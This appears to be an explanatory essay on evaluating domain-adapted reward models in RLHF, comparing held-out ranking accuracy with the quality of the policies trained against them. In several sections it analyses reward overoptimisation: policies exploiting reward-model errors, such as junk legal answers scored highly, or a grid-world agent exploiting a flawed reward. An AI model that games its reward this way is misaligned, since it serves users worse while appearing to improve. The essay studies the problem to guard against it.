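# Judging Domain-Adapted Reward Models by the Policies They Produce

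## What is a domain-adapted reward model, and how can one be judged?

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviour or text, standing in for human judgement while developers train an AI system, called the policy. It is useful where people can recognise a good result more easily than they can write a rule for one, as when most readers can say which of two answers helped them more but nobody has a formula for a helpful answer. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the approach as separating what to achieve from how to achieve it. The reward model learns the goal from people, and the policy learns how to reach it by trial and error. The best-known application is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of turning a raw language model into an assistant. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of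 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) breaks RLHF into three steps: collecting human feedback, fitting a reward model to it, and optimising the policy against that model.

A domain-adapted reward model learns from labels gathered in one setting, the source domain, and is used in another, the target domain, where labels are few or absent. Researchers usually call the adaptation a success if the model then ranks more target-domain examples the way human labellers do. But reward models are used to train policies, and training pushes a policy towards whatever scores well, even if it is bad, so better ranking may not lead to a better policy.

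### From comparisons to scores

The raw material is a set of comparisons. A language model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a labeller picks the better one. To turn such choices into numerical scores, most researchers use the Bradley-Terry model, which ties the probability of a choice to the difference between two scores:

P(a beats b) = σ(R(a) − R(b)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

R is the reward, and σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. If two responses have equal scores, the formula gives each an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of three points gives it 95%. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) presents this as a modelling assumption, and real labellers may not follow it.

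Training adjusts the reward model so that it assigns high probability to the labellers' choices. For each comparison, the loss is −log σ(R(chosen) − R(rejected)). This is close to zero when the chosen response scores much higher than the rejected one, and grows roughly in proportion to the gap when it scores much lower.

The formula uses only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a model scores the better and worse responses to one prompt at 101 and 100, and those to another prompt at 1 and 0. It ranks both pairs correctly, and its loss would be the same if the first pair also scored 1 and 0. But it scores the worse response to the first prompt 99 points above the better response to the second. This is harmless when choosing between responses to one prompt, but it causes problems for any method that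 compares scores across prompts.

### Optimising a policy against the scores

The simplest way to use a finished reward model is best-of-n sampling, which samples n responses from the policy, scores them all, and keeps the highest-scoring one. The policy's parameters don't change, so all the improvement comes from selection. A larger n means more optimisation pressure, because the reward model's score is used to select from more candidates.

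A common measure of this pressure is the KL divergence from the starting policy, or how far the distribution of responses has moved. It is the average, over responses that the optimised policy produces, of the logarithm of each response's probability under that policy divided by its probability under the starting policy. For best-of-n, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, use the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives about 0.6 for n = 4, 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000, so each further unit of divergence requires far more samples than the last.

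Reinforcement learning changes the policy itself. In proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the policy answers a batch of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the algorithm raises the probability of those that did better than expected. It restrains each update so that the policy does not lurch away from its previous version. A newer relative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. Either way, developers usually subtract a KL penalty from the reward, so that the policy maximises

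average of R(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π0)

where x is a prompt, y a response, π the policy in training and π0 the policy it started from. A large β keeps π close to home, where the reward model has seen similar text. With β at zero, only the length of training and the algorithm's own caution limit the drift.

The KL figure is a good measure of optimisation pressure within one method but a poor one for comparing methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning increases KL much more than best-of-n does for the same amount of optimisation, because best-of-n searches close to the starting policy while each PPO step builds on the one before.

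### Labels in one place, use in another

An ordinary comparison is cheap. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports between ten seconds and five minutes of work per pair, at an estimated cost of $0.10 to $0.70, but it also describes pairs that people without expert knowledge could not easily judge. Such pairs are common in medicine. In *ClinAlign* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), 111 physicians spent 632 hours on 7,034 pairs of answers to medical questions, at a cost of $15,173, or about $2 a pair. Three physicians judged each pair, and physicians also revised a written scoring guide for each one. Recruiting that many physicians is probably harder than covering the cost.

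Lay labels would have been a poor substitute for the physicians' labels. The physicians agreed with the original users' choices on only 60 to 64% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Developers also can't simply use a language model instead. *ProMedical* (2026) analyses the errors that GPT-4.1 made as a medical judge before experts corrected it. In about a third of these errors, the model missed a real violation of the criteria, most often because it misread a specialised medical definition.

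Language and conversation length, as well as expertise, limit the supply of preference data. Lin, Son and colleagues (2026) note in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* that large collections of comparisons exist for only a handful of languages. Casper and colleagues point out that a fixed budget forces a choice between efficient, high-quality feedback and feedback on long conversations.

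A developer might have 20,000 comparisons of short English answers to legal questions and want to train an assistant that writes long answers, or answers in Korean. The developer can generate any number of these answers but has no preference labels for them. *Aligning LLMs with Domain Invariant Reward Models* (Wu and Choudhury, 2025) studies similar cases, transferring preferences from English to Korean, Thai and Chinese, and from short fragments of argument to full student essays. *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses the same setup, with labelled preferences in the source domain and only prompts and responses in the target domain. Three families of methods try to make up for the missing labels.

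Importance weighting keeps the source labels and changes how much each one counts. It rests on an identity. For any loss ℓ on a comparison z,

E_target[ℓ(z)] = E_source[ (p_target(z) / p_source(z)) · ℓ(z) ]

where E is an average over the named domain and p(z) is the probability of meeting z there. To see why it holds, write the left side as a sum of p_target(z) · ℓ(z), then multiply and divide each term by p_source(z). If long answers make up 5% of the developer's comparisons and half of what the assistant will write, each long comparison gets a weight of 10 and each short one a weight of about 0.5. The weighted source loss then estimates the loss on the target mix, with no new labels.

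Half the total weight now falls on a twentieth of the data, so a few odd labels can swing the result. Ackermann and colleagues describe ways to flatten the weights, which make the estimate more stable but add some bias. The identity itself fails wherever the target contains something that the source never does, such as Korean comparisons when the source has only English ones.

Another way to adapt a reward model is to train it to produce domain-invariant features, which are distributed similarly in the source and target domains. A language model turns each prompt and response into a list of numbers, an embedding, from which a final layer computes the score. Wu and Choudhury add a second output, a critic, which learns to tell source embeddings from target embeddings and so estimates the distance between the two groups. They train the body of the network against the critic to shrink that distance,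 and train the reward output on the labelled source comparisons as usual. If English and Korean answers end up in the same region of the embedding space, a scoring rule learned from the English ones has some chance of working on the Korean ones. It may still fail, because the two groups can overlap as a whole without the good Korean answers landing among the good English ones.

Pseudo-labelling fills the gap with machine-generated labels. He, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Semi-Supervised Reward Modeling via Iterative Self-Training*, train a reward model on the labelled comparisons and use it to predict the winner in each unlabelled pair. They add the predictions whose confidence reaches a threshold (0.8 in their experiments) to the training set, retrain, and repeat. The threshold is essential because a model that trains on all its own predictions learns nothing new. Karouzos and colleagues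 instead have a larger teacher model write a new response to each target prompt, and they label that response the winner over the one already in the dataset. Xu and colleagues label single responses rather than pairs. Arbitrary offsets between prompts would distort these labels, so they first push the average score of every labelled pair towards zero.

None of this shows what target-domain users want if their preferences differ from those of the source labellers. Karouzos and colleagues list the implicit criteria behind preferences, along with style and topic, among the things that may shift. In the weighting scheme of Ackermann and colleagues, the labeller's probability of choosing one response over the other cancels out of the ratio, which is valid only if preferences are the same in both domains. That assumption would fail if Korean readers preferred more formal answers, and unlabelled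 Korean text would give little sign of it. Labels from a teacher model may match the target users' preferences more closely, but they carry the teacher's own preferences.

### Two ways to judge the result

Held-out accuracy is the share of labelled comparisons, unseen in training, that the reward model ranks as the labeller did. If it ranks 700 of 1,000 Korean pairs the same way, its accuracy is 70%. The developer therefore needs some target labels, though far fewer than for training. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) explains that a source test measures only whether the model has learned the source preferences, so a target test is needed to find out whether they remain useful elsewhere.

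Accuracy depends only on which response in a pair scores higher, so a lead of 0.01 counts as much as a lead of 10. It also depends on which pairs are in the test. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) therefore define accuracy relative to a distribution of response pairs. They warn that accuracy on a standard benchmark may be misleading when the policy being trained writes responses quite different from those in the benchmark.

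The physicians in the study by Lyu and colleagues were unanimous on 55.2% of pairs and split two to one on the rest, so two of them agreed about 70% of the time on average. A model that copied one physician perfectly would score about 70% against another, which means 100% is not a sensible ceiling either.

The alternative is to look at the policy outcome: optimise a policy against the reward model and measure how good its responses really are. Write J(π) for the average true reward of the responses that policy π produces. Policy regret is the true reward lost by optimising the learned reward instead of the true one. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, give it a precise form, in which J_max and J_min are the best and worst true rewards available to any policy within a set KL divergence of the start:

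regret = (J_max − J(π)) / (J_max − J_min)

Zero means that nothing was lost, and one means that the policy is as bad as the KL limit permits. Nobody can search all those policies, so Wen and colleagues calculate a substitute:

(J(π) − J(π0)) / (J(π*) − J(π0))

Here π* is a policy optimised directly against the true reward, from the same start and with the same settings as π. They call this the normalised drop ratio. The name is misleading, because the ratio measures how much of π*'s gain over the starting policy π achieves, so higher is better. Suppose the starting policy earns a true reward of 2 and training on the true reward raises it to 4. A policy trained on the learned reward that reaches 3 scores 0.5, while one that ends at 1.5 scores −0.25 because training made it worse than the starting policy. The ratio can exceed 1 because π* is the policy that training happened to find, which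 may not be the best one.

Measuring accuracy takes one pass over a fixed test set, while measuring a policy outcome takes a full round of optimisation for every reward model under test. Wen and colleagues add that a bad policy may be due to either the reward model or the optimiser, and the outcome alone does not show which. The outcome also depends on how strongly the policy is optimised against the reward model. At n = 1, best-of-n returns the starting policy whatever the reward model, and differences between reward models appear only as n grows. A single outcome is therefore hard to interpret unless n or the KL divergence is reported with it.

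### Who supplies the true reward?

Computing J(π) requires a true reward, and nobody has one for human preferences that a computer can query. People could judge the policy at every stage of training, but this is expensive, especially when the effects are small. Gao and colleagues avoided the problem with what is now called the gold-reward set-up. They took an existing reward model with 6 billion parameters and treated its scores as the true reward. They used this gold model to label 100,000 pairs of responses, always marking the higher-scoring response as preferred. They then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of those labels and held back the rest for testing. Finally, they optimised policies against the small models and measured the gold score at each level of optimisation pressure, which shows where the small model's score diverges from true quality.

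Wen and colleagues reduced the training this setup needs. They trained ten reward models on copies of one dataset, each with a different fraction of the labels flipped, then treated each model in turn as the true reward and the other nine as learned rewards. This gave 90 pairs of a true and a learned reward from ten training runs.

However, the gold model is only a substitute for human judges. Its labels are always consistent, whereas the physicians disagreed on nearly half their pairs. It may also share weaknesses with the reward models trained on its labels. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, all the reward models had the same basic architecture, so a policy might exploit a weakness common to the gold model and the reward model it was trained on, and look better than it is.

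Domain adaptation makes this harder because the gold model has to be right in the target domain. A gold model trained on little Korean may not judge Korean answers reliably, and the shortage of Korean labels is the reason for adapting a reward model. Some researchers use a general-purpose language model as the judge instead, but it also has to be right in the target domain. Karouzos and colleagues checked their judge against three human annotators on 60 question-answering items per domain. It agreed with the humans 62 to 80% of the time, and the humans agreed with one another 69 to 77% of the time.

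## Why can a reward model rank new-domain labels well and still produce a bad policy?

Held-out accuracy and policy outcome depend on different responses. Suppose a developer has English comparisons of legal answers and wants an assistant that writes in Korean. The labelled English pairs come from one distribution. The Korean answers used to adapt and test the reward model come from a second, either the starting policy or an existing dataset. The answers the policy writes after optimisation come from a third, and none of them exist when the developer measures accuracy.

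Adaptation aims to make the reward model reliable on the Korean test answers. Optimisation then moves the policy away from those answers and towards whatever scores well. An answer may score well because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, so overrated answers tend to become more common as optimisation goes on. Other shifts, such as the arrival of a new group of users, don't particularly favour answers that the reward model misjudges. *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) similarly attributes overoptimisation to the policy drifting during training towards responses unlike those in the labelled data, where the reward model is least certain and may give high scores to responses that people would dislike.

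### A bound that ends at the target domain

Wu and Choudhury prove a bound for DIAL, their method for learning domain-invariant features:

target error ≤ source error + 2 · K · L_σ · W1(source, target)

The error is the average of σ(R(worse) − R(better)), the probability the Bradley-Terry formula assigns to the wrong choice. K is the most the score can change when a response moves by one unit of distance, and L_σ is the steepest slope of σ, which is 1/4. W1, the Wasserstein distance, is the smallest average distance the source examples must move to match the target examples. If K is 1, the source error is 0.30 and W1 is 0.2, the target error is at most 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.40. The idea behind the proof is that a short move changes the scores only a little, so moving all the source examples a short distance onto the target ones can't change the average error by much.

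This does not guarantee accuracy, because every wrongly ranked pair has an error of at least 0.5, so a model with an average error of 0.40 could still get as many as 80% of pairs wrong. The proof also drops the record of which response won, so it works only if preferences carry over from source to target. Wu and Choudhury describe a case where they would not, in which the task is to pick the odd one out of a list. Each source list has several fruits and one vegetable, while each target list has several vegetables and one fruit. A model could match the two sets of embeddings overall while learning the rule "not fruit", which is right for the source lists and wrong for the target lists. Both terms on the right of the bound would then be small, but the target error would be large.

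Even if preferences do carry over, no term in the bound depends on the policy. Applying the same inequality again, from the target domain to the optimised policy, gives

policy error ≤ target error + (K/2) · W1(target, policy)

Optimisation moves the policy's responses further from those used to adapt the reward model. Adaptation doesn't limit this distance unless the developer repeats the adaptation on the policy's new responses, as Wu and Choudhury do in one experiment. Even a low policy error wouldn't rule out a bad policy, because it covers only pairs of responses that the policy now writes. The policy may have stopped writing better responses that the reward model underrated, and those would hardly ever appear in the pairs.

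### When accuracy does predict the outcome

In some conditions accuracy is a good guide. Suppose the reward model's score is the true reward plus independent noise, and both have normal distributions. If ρ is the correlation between the score and the true reward, then

accuracy = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

For two responses chosen at random, the differences in their scores and in their true rewards are also normal, with the same correlation ρ. The model ranks the pair correctly when the two differences have the same sign, and the formula is the standard result for the probability of this. Wen and colleagues derive the same quantity as an integral, which they evaluate numerically.

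The correlation ρ also determines the gain from best-of-n. A response that scores one standard deviation above average has, on average, a true reward ρ standard deviations above average. Selecting by score therefore achieves a fraction ρ of the gain from selecting by true reward, for any n. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to a ρ of 0.59 and 80% to 0.81, so raising accuracy from 70% to 80% would give 38% more improvement from the same number of samples.

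Stronger optimisation does no harm in this case, because the true reward keeps rising with n. It rises by only ρ² points for each point of score gained, which is about 0.35 points at 70% accuracy and 0.65 points at 80%. Wen and colleagues call this the regressional Goodhart effect, a mild version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people optimise for it.

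Not all of their own reward models did so well. When the gold model was trained on clean labels, the gold score hardly fell as they raised n towards 1,280. When it was trained on data with 15% of the labels flipped, the gold score fell noticeably under nearly every learned reward model, including some about as accurate as models in the first group. Independent normal noise can't produce a decline like that, so some of the errors must have depended on what the responses were like.

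### What one per cent of bad responses can do

A made-up example shows how much such errors can matter. Suppose 1% of the Korean answers are junk, such as confident answers that cite nonexistent statutes, and each has a true value of −3. The true values of the other 99% follow a standard normal distribution. The unadapted reward model ranks pairs of ordinary answers correctly 70% of the time and gives junk its lowest scores. The adapted model ranks ordinary pairs correctly 80% of the time but gives junk its highest scores. This could happen if the English labels included no such answers and adaptation placed them among the good ones.

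In a test set of 1,000 random pairs, about 980 contain two ordinary answers and 20 contain one junk answer. The unadapted model gets 686 of the ordinary pairs and all 20 of the junk pairs right, for an accuracy of 70.6%. The adapted model gets 784 of the ordinary pairs right but none of the junk pairs, for an accuracy of 78.4%, so by the usual standard adaptation has worked.

Now use each model for best-of-n. Write m_n for the expected highest value among n draws from a standard normal distribution: 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.34 for n = 64. The unadapted model picks junk only if the whole batch is junk, so its expected true reward is close to 0.59 · m_n. The adapted model picks junk whenever the batch contains any, so its expected true reward is

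0.99^n · 0.81 · m_n − 3 · (1 − 0.99^n)

| n | KL divergence | Batches containing junk | True reward, unadapted model | True reward, adapted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1% | −0.03 | −0.03 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 4% | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| 8 | 1.2 | 8% | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 15% | 1.04 | 0.77 |
| 64 | 3.2 | 47% | 1.38 | −0.43 |

The adapted model is better at n = 4, equal at n = 8 and worse at higher n. True reward under the adapted model peaks at about 0.84, near n = 10, and by n = 50 picking an answer at random would be better than using the model. A developer who measured policy outcomes only at n = 4 would also have chosen the adapted model, so a test under light optimisation can mislead in the same way as accuracy.

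### What accuracy leaves out

Accuracy gives a mistake the same weight wherever it falls in the ranking, while best-of-n with a large n depends almost entirely on the top. If the adapted model in the example placed junk in the middle of its ranking instead of at the top, it would get about half of the 20 junk pairs right, and its accuracy would rise by one point, to 79.4%. Its true reward at n = 64 would rise from −0.43 to 1.89, because an answer with a middling score almost never has the highest score among 64.

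The severity of a mistake matters too. If junk had a true value of −30 instead of −3, perhaps because a client might act on the false citation, the adapted model's accuracy would still be 78.4%, but its true reward at n = 4 would fall from 0.68 to −0.38.

For reinforcement learning, the size of the score matters as well as its rank. Liu and colleagues give the standard formula for the policy that maximises the reward minus a KL penalty:

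π(y|x) is proportional to π0(y|x) · exp(R(x, y)/β)

The best policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with its score. Suppose β is 1 and the scores of ordinary answers follow a standard normal distribution. If every junk answer scores 5, junk grows from 1% of the policy's answers to 48%, and if every junk answer scores 8, it grows to 95%. Ranking accuracy is the same in both cases because junk still ranks first.

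An error in the reward model may also be harmless because the policy can't reach the states where it occurs. Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020), in *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, found this in a small grid world where an agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching a goal block that appeared in one of two corners. When they inspected a reward model trained directly on the true rewards, they found that it had instead learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible and 1 otherwise. This rule worked because the agent covers the block when it reaches it.

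They then put goal blocks in both corners, so that one was always visible. The reward model's outputs were now badly wrong, at about 0 for reaching a goal and slightly below 0 elsewhere. Yet policies trained on it did almost as well as policies trained on the true reward, because reaching a goal still scored higher than not reaching one. Michaud and colleagues also describe how the same reward model could produce a bad policy. If the world contained an object that removed all the goal blocks, the agent would exploit the reward model's flaw by going to that object, and would earn no true reward.

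### A perfect ranking that barely moves the policy

A reward model can also fail by giving the policy too little to learn from. Razin and colleagues study this through reward variance, the variance of the scores across a policy's responses to the same prompt. Because accuracy ignores the gaps between scores, a perfectly accurate reward model can have very little reward variance.

The gaps between scores matter because in policy gradient methods, such as PPO and GRPO, each response changes the policy in proportion to how far its score is from the average for that prompt. If all the responses the policy is likely to generate score between 0.500 and 0.501, each change is tiny, even if the reward model ranks the responses perfectly. Responses with very different scores would produce larger changes, but the policy almost never generates them.

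Razin and colleagues prove that the time needed for the average reward to rise by a chosen amount is at least

c / V^(1/3)

V is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The number c depends on the chosen amount, the maximum response length, the strength of the KL penalty, and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. Shrinking every gap tenfold cuts the variance a hundredfold, which makes the minimum time about 4.6 times as long if c stays the same. The result holds for both the true reward and the reward model's score. The proof also shows that the higher derivatives shrink along with the gradient, because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly once training began.

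The theorem assumes scores between −1 and 1, infinitely small training steps and exact gradients, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a sample of responses. Two further theorems also assume that the policy is tabular, meaning it has a separate adjustable number for every possible response to every prompt instead of a neural network.

One theorem shows that, for any starting policy, some perfectly accurate reward model takes arbitrarily long to raise the true reward by a chosen amount, while an almost completely inaccurate one raises it quickly. The inaccurate model scores one good response far above the rest and ranks nearly all other pairs the wrong way round. The policy settles on the good response, so the wrong rankings do no damage. The true reward rises quickly only if the starting policy already produces that response fairly often. The theorem does not imply that accuracy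 is harmful, because a more general version covers almost any two levels of accuracy. At nearly every level, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly.

Best-of-n doesn't have this problem, because it uses only the order of the scores. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for best-of-n.

Multiplying all the scores by a large number may not help when the true gradient is tiny. Random error may dominate the estimate of the gradient, and multiplying the scores magnifies that error too. In preliminary experiments, Razin and colleagues found that rescaling did not change the pattern of their results.

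In the main experiments, they used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward and trained a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of response pairs from the starting policy and from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of responses by other models. They built a sixth by shrinking the gaps between the gold scores while keeping their order, and put all the scores on a common scale.

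| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect order, small gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

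The perfectly accurate model with small gaps raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of epochs (passes through the training prompts), even training on the gold reward itself raised it more slowly than training on one of the learned models. But with longer training, the gold reward levelled off sooner under the learned models, and could fall.

After one epoch, reward variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in gold reward. Accuracy correlated negatively with the gain, at −0.28 when measured on the policy's own responses and −0.51 on UltraFeedback. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. These figures come from only a few reward models, and the researchers built one of them to be accurate but slow to improve the policy. They note that accuracy would not necessarily correlate negatively with the gain in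 other sets of models.

Of the five trained models, which have more bearing on domain adaptation, the one trained without pairs from the policy was the most accurate on UltraFeedback and the least accurate on the policy's own responses. Razin and colleagues report that models with this profile trained policies poorly and tended to cause overoptimisation. A developer who chose by accuracy on UltraFeedback would have picked the wrong model. An adaptation method might also narrow the score gaps among target responses without changing their order, which accuracy on target labels would not reveal.

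Reward variance depends on the policy as well as on the reward model, so the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another. The third theorem uses two good responses, A and B. The first reward model gives A a high score and every other response the same low score, and the second does this for B. A policy that often generates A and almost never generates B learns quickly from the first model and hardly at all from the second. The reverse is true for a policy that often generates B. This can happen even when both policies start with the same average true reward.

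To test this, Razin and colleagues trained several language models against four public reward models, whose scores on the accuracy benchmark RewardBench ranged from 65.4 to 90.9. The reward model that produced the highest gold reward varied with the starting policy. The reward model with the lowest RewardBench score had the highest reward variance for every policy, and training against it produced the largest rise in the reward it assigned, but its inaccuracy prevented a larger rise in gold reward. So a developer who adapts a reward model with one policy's responses and then uses it to train another policy needs to recheck both accuracy and variance for the new policy.

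### What would restore a guarantee?

One way to avoid a bad policy is to label the responses that matter. Liu and colleagues measure how well the labels cover a given policy's responses with a coefficient, C, which compares the reward model's errors on those responses with its errors on the labelled pairs. If C is 2, a reward model with a typical error of 0.1 on the labelled pairs underestimates that policy's advantage over a baseline by at most 0.2. If the policy writes responses that the labels don't cover, C may be very large or infinite.

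Their algorithm judges each candidate policy pessimistically, using a reward model that fits the labels well but gives that policy a low reward. It then picks the policy that does best on this test. A policy full of unlabelled junk would do badly, because some reward model that fits the labels would give junk a very low score. The labels therefore only have to cover the good policy that the developer hopes to match, not everything that a policy might write. With N labelled comparisons, the gap in true reward between that policy and the algorithm's choice shrinks in proportion to (C² + 1)/√N, apart from a smaller term for the KL divergence.

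This guarantee covers the pessimistic algorithm but not ordinary PPO against a single reward model. It also assumes that the Bradley-Terry formula is correct and that the true reward is among the reward models under consideration. Its constants are so large that, if rewards range from 0 to 5 and C is 1, the bound needs about 30 million comparisons before it rules out even the largest possible gap. The bound is more useful for showing what the outcome depends on than for deciding how many labels to buy.

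Liu and colleagues also derive a practical version without a separate reward model. It trains the policy directly on comparisons, as direct preference optimisation (DPO) does, but adds a term for imitating the preferred responses. GPT-4 preferred the result to plain DPO on 56% of 150 test prompts for one language model and 54% for another, and chance could explain margins that small.

The theory guarantees little for domain adaptation. Only labelled comparisons count, so unlabelled target responses don't increase N or reduce C. When the prompts change, the bound grows by a factor equal to the largest weight that importance weighting would give to any prompt. Offsetting a factor of 10 takes 100 times as many labels, and moving from English to Korean prompts makes the factor infinite, which leaves no guarantee. The regret bound for EPIC, a distance between reward functions, also depends on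 which situations the comparison covers.

One safeguard is to limit how far the policy can move from its starting point. Best-of-n sampling does this by drawing n responses from the starting policy and keeping the highest-scoring one, so no response can become more than n times as likely as it was. If the highest-scoring response isn't the best of the n, the true reward lost is at most the sum of the scoring errors on those responses. The expected loss is therefore at most n times the average error on the starting policy's responses. This bound holds for any reward model, but it requires measuring the error in units of true reward, which held-out accuracy doesn't do.

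A limit on KL divergence gives less protection against rare responses. In the junk example, a policy could make half of its answers junk at a KL divergence of only 1.6. Best-of-n reaches that divergence at about n = 13, where the adapted model picks junk 12% of the time. If one answer in a million were junk instead of one in a hundred, a policy could still produce junk half the time at a KL divergence of 6.2. A test set of a few thousand pairs would almost certainly contain no junk answers at that rate.

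## How well does held-out accuracy predict policy quality in experiments?

In theory, how well held-out accuracy predicts policy quality depends on which mistakes the reward model makes and how much the policy exploits them. Researchers test this by measuring the accuracy of several reward models, optimising a policy against each, and correlating accuracy with policy quality. The published correlations range from about 0.2 to about 0.9. None of these studies compared a reward model before and after domain adaptation, so they provide only indirect evidence about adaptation.

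Most of these experiments report either Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the points follow a straight line, or Spearman's, which uses only the rank order. Both are 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

### Ninety pairs of reward models

Wen and colleagues trained their ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which was also the starting policy. Each was trained on about 105,000 comparisons, with a different share of the labels flipped, and each served in turn as the gold reward. The researchers measured accuracy on response pairs from RewardBench, labeled by the gold reward, and the policies answered the benchmark's 2,733 prompts. They ran best-of-n up to n = 1,280, which took 35 million responses, and PPO without a KL penalty.

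The Spearman correlation between held-out accuracy and policy outcome was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Kendall's τ is easier to interpret because it comes from counting pairs. It was 0.66 for best-of-n, which means that the more accurate of two reward models gave the better policy about 83% of the time. For PPO, τ was 0.47, or about 73% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Accuracy was less useful for picking the one reward model that would produce the best policy. Wen and colleagues took the most accurate reward model in each set, found where its policy ranked, and averaged the reciprocals of those ranks, so that first place counts as 1 and second place as 0.5. The average was 0.63 for best-of-n and 0.52 for PPO, compared with 0.31 for picking at random from nine. Reward models with almost the same accuracy often produced policies of quite different quality, and Wen and colleagues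 describe the overall link between accuracy and policy quality as weak.

Even these figures may overstate how well accuracy predicts policy quality for adapted reward models. Random label flips probably degrade a reward model fairly evenly across responses, so its accuracy on one set of responses is a good guide to its accuracy on another. Adaptation may affect a reward model far less evenly.

Wen and colleagues also tested PPO with a KL penalty. The Spearman correlation rose from 0.48 with no penalty to 0.67 with a penalty of 0.05, then fell to 0.63 with a penalty of 0.1. They suggest that the penalty keeps the policy closer to its starting point, where the reward model's errors are more predictable. But the most accurate reward model became less likely to produce the best policy, and its average reciprocal rank fell from 0.52 to 0.38. Differences of 0.1 between PPO correlations may mean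 little, because the main experiment found a correlation of 0.61, not 0.48, with the same reward models and nominally the same setting.

### When the test differs from the use

In the main experiment, the accuracy test and the policy used the same prompts. A developer adapting a reward model can rarely arrange that, because users will ask things that no test set contains. Wen and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite a growing share of the test prompts, either rewording them or replacing them with new prompts of the same kind. Both are small changes compared with moving from English to Korean. Under best-of-n, rewording did little to weaken the correlation between accuracy and outcome. Under PPO, the correlation kept falling as they rewrote more prompts.

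The two algorithms differed in a similar way when the prompts were sorted by subject. Under best-of-n, accuracy on maths prompts correlated at 0.61 with the outcome on maths prompts, while accuracy on chat, coding or safety prompts correlated at 0.24 to 0.34. A developer using best-of-n for maths should therefore test on maths. Under PPO, accuracy on maths prompts correlated with the maths outcome at only 0.15, lower than the 0.31 for safety prompts. Wen and colleagues suggest that different kinds of prompt affect one another during PPO because a single policy learns from all of them.

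Drawing the test responses from the policy itself did not reliably make accuracy a better predictor of policy quality. With responses from Llama-3-8B, the model that was later optimised, the Spearman correlation was 0.64 for best-of-n and 0.65 for PPO. With the original RewardBench responses, which came from a mixture of other models, it was 0.75 and 0.61. However, the Llama-3-8B responses came from the policy before optimisation.

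The quality of the test responses affected how well accuracy predicted policy quality more than which model wrote them. Wen and colleagues ranked many responses to each prompt by gold reward and built test pairs from different parts of the ranking. The most predictive tests for best-of-n paired a middling response with a poor one, while those for PPO paired a very good response with a middling one, probably because PPO pushes the policy further up the quality range. A developer with few target labels would struggle to build such a test, because sorting the responses requires something close to the true reward.

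Adding responses to each prompt is more practical. Five responses give ten pairs to compare instead of one, which raised the correlation from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. These gains are small, but the result also depended less on which responses were in the test set, and its standard deviation across resampled test sets fell from about 0.04 to less than 0.02. For a fixed total number of responses, more responses per prompt generally worked better than more prompts.

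Labels cost money, though, and ranking five responses takes more comparisons than ranking two. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons and simulated labellers who sometimes make mistakes, extra responses still helped under best-of-n, but the benefit faded quickly when the budget was small. Extra responses gave no significant advantage under PPO.

### Evidence in accuracy's favour

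All these experiments used a reward model in place of human judgement. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) used people instead in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*. They trained language models with different reward models, put the trained models on a public platform where users compare answers, and treated the users' ratings as the true outcome. Of 12 metrics measured across 12 domains, accuracy on a well-chosen set of real human comparisons best predicted those ratings. Scores on the older RewardBench predicted them poorly, so a developer who had seen only RewardBench might have concluded that accuracy was a poor metric, when the fault was in the test pairs.

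The test gave policies limited opportunity to exploit the reward models' errors. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *R-Align* that Frick and colleagues trained their policies by direct preference optimisation, which learns from a fixed set of responses. A policy trained this way doesn't generate new responses during training, so it can't learn from new ones that the reward model overrates.

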